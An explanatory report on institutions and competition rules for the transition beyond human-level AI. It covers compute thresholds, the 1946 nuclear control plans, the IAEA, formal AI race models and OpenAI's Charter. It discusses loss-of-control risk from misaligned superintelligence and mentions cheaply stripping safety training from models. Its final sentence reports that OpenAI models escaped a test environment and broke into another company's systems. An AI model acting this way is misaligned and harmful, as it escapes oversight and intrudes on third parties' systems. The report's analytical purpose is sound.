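# Institutions and Competition Rules for the Transition Beyond Human-Level AI

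## What the transition is and what could govern it

The transition beyond human-level AI is the period that begins when machines can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work and runs through the first years after they become far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Nobody knows whether or when it will begin, or how long it would last. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to govern it, most of which involve international bodies, control of the computing power that AI needs, or rules on how rival developers may compete and cooperate. Most of these measures are still only proposals, but some, such as American limits on selling advanced chips to China, are already in force.

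### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a system must perform most tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A treaty that took effect "at AGI" would therefore bind much earlier under the DeepMind definition, and the transition would be longer.

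Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. In a demanding version of this definition, Genewein and colleagues require that it reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that it do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with later tools they might build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

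Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could carry AI from one level to the other. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, for everything from a little AI help with human research to a process with no humans in it. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Recursive self-improvement has begun in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's.

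Self-improvement is also only one possible route. Genewein and colleagues list three others: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and very large groups of human-level systems working together. The last could make it hard to stop at human level, because a developer that has one such system can run a million copies if it has enough chips.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI already does much of the work of making AI, though people still choose most of the goals. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. The company's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The best closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves, are a few months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone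 can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, while the research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January. Forecasts of future progress vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that put the chance of AI being able to outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. Expected timelines have shortened quickly in recent years. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. Genewein and colleagues think AI could pass human level and reach superintelligence within the next decade or two.

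### Why the passage is a problem of its own

Safety rules for cars, aircraft and medicines took decades to develop, often after people had died. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes these industries as the model for regulating AI at its present stage. He also sees a problem with the comparison, because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

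The pace is high even without any feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows roughly tenfold each year. They get this by multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms.

A feedback loop could speed up AI progress, and Ord sets out the simplest model of how. Suppose AI capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kAʳ, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects something to break the pattern first. Ord's addition is to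 consider the generation time, which is how long the loop takes to get from one system to its successor. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero, the curve can be very steep but never vertical. A regulator could therefore limit the speed of growth by lengthening the loop. Enforced pauses at set levels of capability, which Ord mentions as one possible restriction, would work this way.

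*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how strong the loop is now. Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight unpublished research problems to 20 AI models and 24 human experts. The models and experts only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into an existing forecasting model, its median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

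That shift calls for some caution because the problems had quick feedback and easily checked answers, which is not true of all research. The models also improved much more slowly at reaching better results than at reaching good results sooner. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

Another objection is that real-world experiments, rather than thinking, limit the pace of discovery, because they take time however clever the experimenter is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know rather than how intelligent they are. Genewein and colleagues also take this bottleneck seriously, noting that an AI can guess at a new biological mechanism in seconds,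 but cells still grow at their own speed. The objection seems stronger for medicine or chip manufacture than for AI software, where the experiments run on computers. Still, training runs also take time, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

If the transition is short, Ord expects AI progress to outrun safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the harms caused by models of intermediate capability. The leader's advantage would grow too. A 93-day lag is small today, but at ten times the present pace it would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

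The decisions also lie with few people. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but only a handful of developers can pay for training at the frontier, and their choices set the pace for everyone else. This makes governance easier in one way, because few parties need to agree. It is harder because open-weight models lag the frontier by only a short time, so a dangerous ability that only three companies have in March may be free to download by the autumn.

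Most of those who bear the risk have no part in these decisions. The seller and the buyer of an AI system both expect to gain from it, but a third person who never agreed to the sale may lose a job to it or suffer an attack it made possible. The most extreme risk is the alignment problem, the danger that AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence with such goals could harm people as a by-product, by using up resources they need, and could end human control altogether. Citizens of countries with no AI industry would suffer that loss equally, though they cannot vote for any government that regulates one.

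Another reason to settle the rules early is that superintelligence could break an unstated assumption in theories of government, that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly similar power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls this assumption *cognitive comparability* and argues that if superintelligence breaks it, core requirements of governance fail too.

### Three kinds of arrangement

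**International bodies** for AI would work much like the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency through which states agreed on common safety standards for flights. Proposals range from shared safety research, to an agency that regulates superintelligence, to a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if the more ambitious schemes fail. Genewein and colleagues call aligned multilateral governance an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic" target because central global rules have been rare and states compete strongly.

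**Control of compute** regulates AI through the chips it runs on and the data centres that house them. American pharmacies similarly check identification, keep records and limit quantities when they sell cold medicines containing an ingredient used to make methamphetamine. Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 2.4. A training run in which 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion of these operations a second for 100 days uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is a total above which a rule applies. Amodei, for example, proposes that every model above some threshold undergo outside testing for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and that the government have power to block models that fail.

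Compute thresholds give officials a definite number to apply, but they become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years, and will fall below a limit that once covered it. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers could build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so controlling compute looks like a way to gain time.

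The third kind, **rules of competition**, concerns what rivals may do together. A bakery owner may decide alone to bake less bread. But if two rival owners agree to bake less to raise the price, they break antitrust law, the law against agreements and mergers that harm competition (called competition law outside the United States). AI developers that agreed to delay their next models would also be rivals agreeing to hold something back from customers, whatever their motive. One possible remedy is a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that a defined kind of conduct will not be punished. Antitrust law also governs whether one developer may buy another.

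### Who controls what

Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time, decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. They depend on others for chips and computing power. Nvidia designs most of the chips, factories in Taiwan make a large share of the most advanced ones, and a Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and rent them out, so they know who is using a lot of computing power, though not always what for. Google is also a developer, so it has an interest in any rule about access to computing power both as a supplier and as a user.

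The US government has legal authority over Nvidia and most of the leading developers, and it sets the export controls. It has loosened these controls repeatedly, even allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. The Chinese government has authority over the developers of the strongest open-weight models. Other governments have narrower powers. The Netherlands can refuse to export chip-making machines, and the European Union can set terms for selling in its market. The UN can convene all of these governments, but its General Assembly can only make recommendations on most matters. The Security Council can bind members, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

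### The developers' dilemma

No developer wants to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition to that effect by late July 2026, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-developer case, each can race or slow down. If both slow down, they gain time for safety work and neither loses ground. If only one slows down, the other takes the customers and possibly far more. If both race, they finish about level, at greater risk than either would have chosen. Each developer reasons that racing is better whatever its rival does, so both race. A formal model of such a race appeared in 2016. The same reasoning applies to countries, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China.

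A prisoner's dilemma is harsher than the situation some of the companies describe. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer races even when it is certain that the other has slowed down. Anthropic states that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If its rivals feel the same way, they need assurance that the others are slowing down, and reliable checks would provide most of it. But Anthropic also observes that a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead. If a developer would give in to that temptation, checks would need to be backed by penalties. An outsider cannot easily tell which developers would give in.

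Some parties may not think they are in a race. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American companies that have an interest in it. They fear this talk will be self-fulfilling.

Either way, a mutual slowdown would depend on verification, meaning that each party could check whether the others were keeping the agreement without relying on their word. This is hard with AI because, as Anthropic notes, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many innocent uses. The parties would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that verification is possible for a complex technology. But regimes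 like that took decades to build, and the company does not believe there will be that much time with AI.

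## 1945 to 2016: Nuclear control and the first model of an AI race

The closest precedent for international control of AI dates from 1946, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb and offered, on conditions, to give it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people inside a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered surrendering it. The attempt failed within a year. States later created a more modest system of inspections under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still operates. The first formal model of an AI race appeared in 2013 and deals with the similar problem of when rivals will accept a danger to everyone in order to finish first.

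### The plans of 1946

Some scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. He had little effect on Roosevelt, who came to see him as a possible security risk. After Hiroshima, international control quickly became official policy. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, led the consultants who wrote most of the plan.

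The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the premise that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The report proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every activity with a military use, from mining to the production of bomb material. Any uranium mine outside the authority would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

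Countries could still run power stations, which the authority would license and inspect. The authority would spread its own plants across many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in phases and keep making bombs until the authority existed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, and therefore depended on the two great powers getting along.

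The plan also relied on denaturing, which meant mixing another isotope into uranium or plutonium with the intended result that the fuel would run a reactor but not explode. The report acknowledged that a skilled and determined state could undo this, and other scientists criticised the idea almost at once. Denaturing never worked well enough to separate safe fuel from dangerous fuel.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal, so he changed it. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of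 the Security Council could veto the punishment. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so American officials could have learned how much uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up almost nothing.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Washington and Moscow each found the other's plan unacceptable.

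Much of the dispute was about who would go first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium and thorium. He said the United States wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

Inspection was a deeper obstacle, which better diplomacy would not have removed. Any search thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme would also have shown American planners where Soviet industry was, and so what to target in a war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied one side without seeming a mortal threat to the other.

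Stalin would probably have refused any version. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb and did not much fear an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko was still "certain" that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

American support was thin as well. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a shrunken army, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch meanwhile spent a great deal of effort on the veto. Critics including Acheson thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the Council's voting rules.

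In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Atomic Development Authority was never created. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote their history with AI in mind, conclude that a proposal which would normally look naive can become government policy if the technology is frightening enough and world politics is already in upheaval. But its supporters will have different reasons, and some will leave once the terms require a real concession. Baruch's team favoured control only as long as the United States did not have to compromise much. Zaidi and Dafoe still think such hard-headed supporters may be essential, because a plan backed only by idealists is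 unlikely to become policy.

Zaidi and Dafoe also found much more muddle than strategy. The science administrator Vannevar Bush complained that atomic policymaking was "completely unorganized". Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, although the basic physics was already published. Scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy bill. Trying to cooperate also carried risks, since talks could leak technical information, slow a country's own programme and offend allies. But Zaidi and Dafoe do not think a better process would have saved the plan. They think it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, perhaps if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong.

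This is one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Some make control harder, since private companies lead AI development, AI is already used throughout the economy, and no event like Hiroshima has made the danger clear to everyone. More nuclear weapons also add little security once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Other differences help, since today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and Zaidi and Dafoe think today's powers have less completely opposed interests.

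The most useful lesson may be that the order of steps matters. A treaty that required China to disclose its data centres before the United States disclosed anything would repeat Baruch's mistake, even if its final terms were fair.

### What states built instead

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 with a much smaller job than the authority proposed in 1946. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, but it owns no mines and holds no monopoly. It now does most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, of all their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China)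 keep theirs but promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares others. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer because each side loses something if it cheats. But when the rewards for being ahead are large, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

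Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the design of every plant that handles it. Operators then keep accounts much as a warehouse does. At regular intervals they measure what is there and calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the measured stock is 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. But no measurement is exact. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

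Inspectors therefore check the state's records by weighing and sampling material themselves, and they leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. For decades they went mainly to sites that the state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at places they had been visiting. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which binds only the states that accept it. The protocol gives inspectors more information, access at short notice and the right to take environmental samples in more places.

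If the accounts do not add up or a state blocks an inspection, the agency's head reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can find the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. It referred Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year.

The IAEA cannot force entry to a site or punish anyone. Sanctions are up to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still protects the five permanent members and their allies. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The five recognised nuclear states choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that this kind of monitoring applies mostly to regional powers, and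 that great powers have not accepted anything so intrusive. That weakens the precedent for AI, where the United States and China matter most.

### Plutonium and model weights

Nuclear accounting works because the stock shrinks when someone takes plutonium. But someone can copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and leave the original untouched, so the calculation above would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

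No country acting alone can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions may even push users toward unsupervised suppliers and machines. It also cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from models with as few as ten well-chosen examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents for one of OpenAI's older models. Like the safeguard in the denatured nuclear fuel of 1946, safety training can be removed, but doing so takes minutes and doesn't require an industrial plant.

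Secrecy is another difference between nuclear weapons and military AI. An inspector can count stored missiles without making them less effective. But a cyberweapon depends on the target not knowing how it works, so Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect states to resist close inspection of their military AI.

Advanced chips are the better equivalent of uranium because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager suggest tracking chips from factory to data centre, since algorithms and data are too easy to copy. The comparison is imperfect because training a model takes far more chips than running a single copy. Chip records might reveal a large training run in progress, but would do little about a finished model that someone has stolen. Gomes wants controls built into the chips and an international body with a role like the IAEA's. No such body exists,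 though proposals for one multiplied from 2023.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare this option with three others: a club of AI powers that keeps the technology from everyone else, a single international monopoly, and dominance by whichever country or company gets far enough ahead. The monopoly is essentially the Acheson-Lilienthal idea. It might need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty among rivals, because a project with a long lead would have time to respond if someone cheated, but countries could lose some of their sovereignty. They think it is too early to say which option is most feasible, and they find no clear case in which major powers limited a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They see one advantage over the nuclear case, because companies do most AI work and courts can fine a company far more easily than anyone can punish a state.

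### A race with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the first formal model of a race to build AI. It appeared as a technical report at Oxford and was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from the range 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

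µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, while differences in skill can be worth up to ten points. If µ is 0.5, even the least capable team can beat the best one by ignoring safety.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

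Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se to it, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e). But in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n. This gives

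s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1,

and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1), with a maximum of 1.

A strong team can be more cautious. The overall risk is 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

If every capability is public, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the two best teams. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. That is worth doing only if it beats s(1 − e), the value of losing. So the leader chooses

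s = Δ/e, with a maximum of 1,

which is the most caution it can afford without tempting the second team to undercut it. The overall risk is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. When µ is larger, the risk is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, with µ = 1.5 and e = 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the first team wins with a 25 percent risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the first team lowers its safety level to 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the first team knows it leads by only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, so the risk is 70 percent. But if the second team's capability were 0.3, the first team would lead by 0.9, and knowing both capabilities would reduce the risk to 10 percent.

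So information can calm a race or inflame it, depending on how close the teams are. The formulas average over every capability the teams might have. With µ still at 1.5, they give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
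| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals', because a weak team then has no special reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival has no special reason to hurry. But knowing every team's position is not always worse than knowing only one's own, as the rows with lower enmity show.

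More teams usually increase the risk because each is less likely to win. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, so with five teams it has less to lose by cutting them, while the advantage in the race is as large as before. When capabilities are public, a larger field also tends to put the top two closer together. More teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then cut precautions and the best of five is seldom weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

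Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They are more hesitant about secrecy because it could make agreements harder to reach.

### How later models changed the result

The percentages depend on strong assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the team with the best score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. There is no inspector or regulator.

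Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add it to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

eᵐᵏ¹/(eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²)

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, the first state wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1 and 95 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

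This changes the finding about information, because when luck matters, cutting corners does less to secure victory in a close race, while states that discover they are far apart can still take fewer risks. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also let the loser affect safety, and find that the risk rises with the loser's influence. Their historical example is Albert Einstein, who urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons and regretted it after learning that Germany had failed to build them. Better information might have prevented a race in that case.

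The team that is behind may pose the greater risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard with only moderate hostility toward the leader, or without much ability, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, though intense rivalry can change that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. Under its payoffs, two safe developers earn 59 points each, while a developer that abandons safety against a safe rival earns 121.6, but only if it avoids disaster. When the chance of disaster is below about 52 percent, abandoning safety is worth the risk and both developers end up unsafe. Above about 92 percent, both stay safe. Between the two, each does best by copying the other, so both could be safe or both unsafe, depending on whether they trust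 each other.

Inspection can change these incentives. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams compete over many rounds, and a team that skips precautions may be caught and earn nothing in that round. Suppose two teams share a market worth 4 points a round, precautions cost 1 point, and an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast. Two safe teams earn 1 point each. A team that skips precautions against a safe rival earns 2.4 points if it isn't caught, so the chance of detection must be above 58 percent to make safety the better choice. A large prize at the end of the race would raise that threshold. Inspectors who rarely catch unsafe teams might therefore change little.

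*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) departs most from the 2013 model. In it, two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each can see and respond to what the other does. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. This risk continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

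The firms can race or pace, where pacing means slowing down so that capability does not run ahead of safety. Suppose that each firm's profit grows by 20 percent a year when both advance at full speed, and that safety advances at half that speed. Pacing then gives up half of that growth, or 10 percentage points. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, they do better by pacing together when the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 10 percent a year. More generally, they do better by pacing together when that risk exceeds (1 − g) times the growth rate of profit at full speed, where g is the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed.

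That does not guarantee that each firm will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of their two main strategies, only racing can last when the risk is low and only pacing can last when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research helps, but racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

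Their finding on secrecy is the opposite of the 2013 one. If a firm can hide a new model before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so has more reason to break an informal truce. In the earlier model, a team could use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Here it can also use information to detect that a rival has sped up, and stop holding back in response. The second situation seems more relevant to governance, since developers and states will deal with each other repeatedly. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows how dangerous the technology is. A firm that thought the risk was low would race even if the risk was high.

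In their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, Rendall and colleagues argue that a country could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. The formal models mostly cover losing the race and losing control, and leave out war. War could come from misjudgment, because AI cannot be counted like missiles and each side might think it was stronger. It could also come from fear, if one country saw its rival's AI starting to improve very quickly and attacked. A large lead lets the winner be more careful in the 2013 model, but it could also increase the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government bent on dominance would use its lead to improve safety.

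They expect a new Baruch Plan to run into many of the old obstacles, but safety research is easier to share because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. Sharing it would also weaken the central trade-off in the 2013 model, since a team that is given a working safety method does not have to slow down as much to be safe. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

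## 2018 to 2026: Company promises, market structure and merger control

In the race models, developers take more care when they have less to lose from a rival's victory. Two early ideas aimed to reduce that loss through company promises. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-minded project was about to reach AGI first, it would stop competing with that project. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed that AI companies pledge to give away part of any extreme profits. OpenAI has never acted on its promise, and no leading developer is known to have made the profit pledge. Competition law is already in force, but authorities have mostly studied the AI industry rather than changed its structure.

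### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made this promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

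This leaves nearly every judgement to OpenAI, including whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. OpenAI never has to apply the clause while it thinks it is ahead. The Charter is not a contract with any rival, so nobody could sue for the promised help, and an agreement to stop competing might itself raise antitrust problems. By 2026 the most obvious candidate for help was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. To apply the clause, OpenAI would have to declare its fiercest competitor trustworthy and then help it win. But Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between the two companies for the race towards more powerful models.

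OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from 2023, repeated the promise and described a cap on investors' returns. The cap was meant to give the company less reason to risk a catastrophe for unlimited profit. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose founding documents commit it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The nonprofit kept control and received shares now worth close to $200 billion.

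*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out OpenAI's earlier promise to stop competing with another AGI project and assist it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects only that the company will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

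However, the Charter may now have some legal force. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the 2025 restructuring on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel Delaware statement. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's compliance, these conditions require the new corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles. In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to explain how it would carry out the commitment. If the campaign is right, the two attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce the promise, but even they would struggle to prove in court that OpenAI should have judged a rival "value-aligned".

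They constrain OpenAI's own safety decisions more tightly. Directors must consider only the company's mission when they make these decisions, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time board members with no known staff of their own can supervise the company properly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

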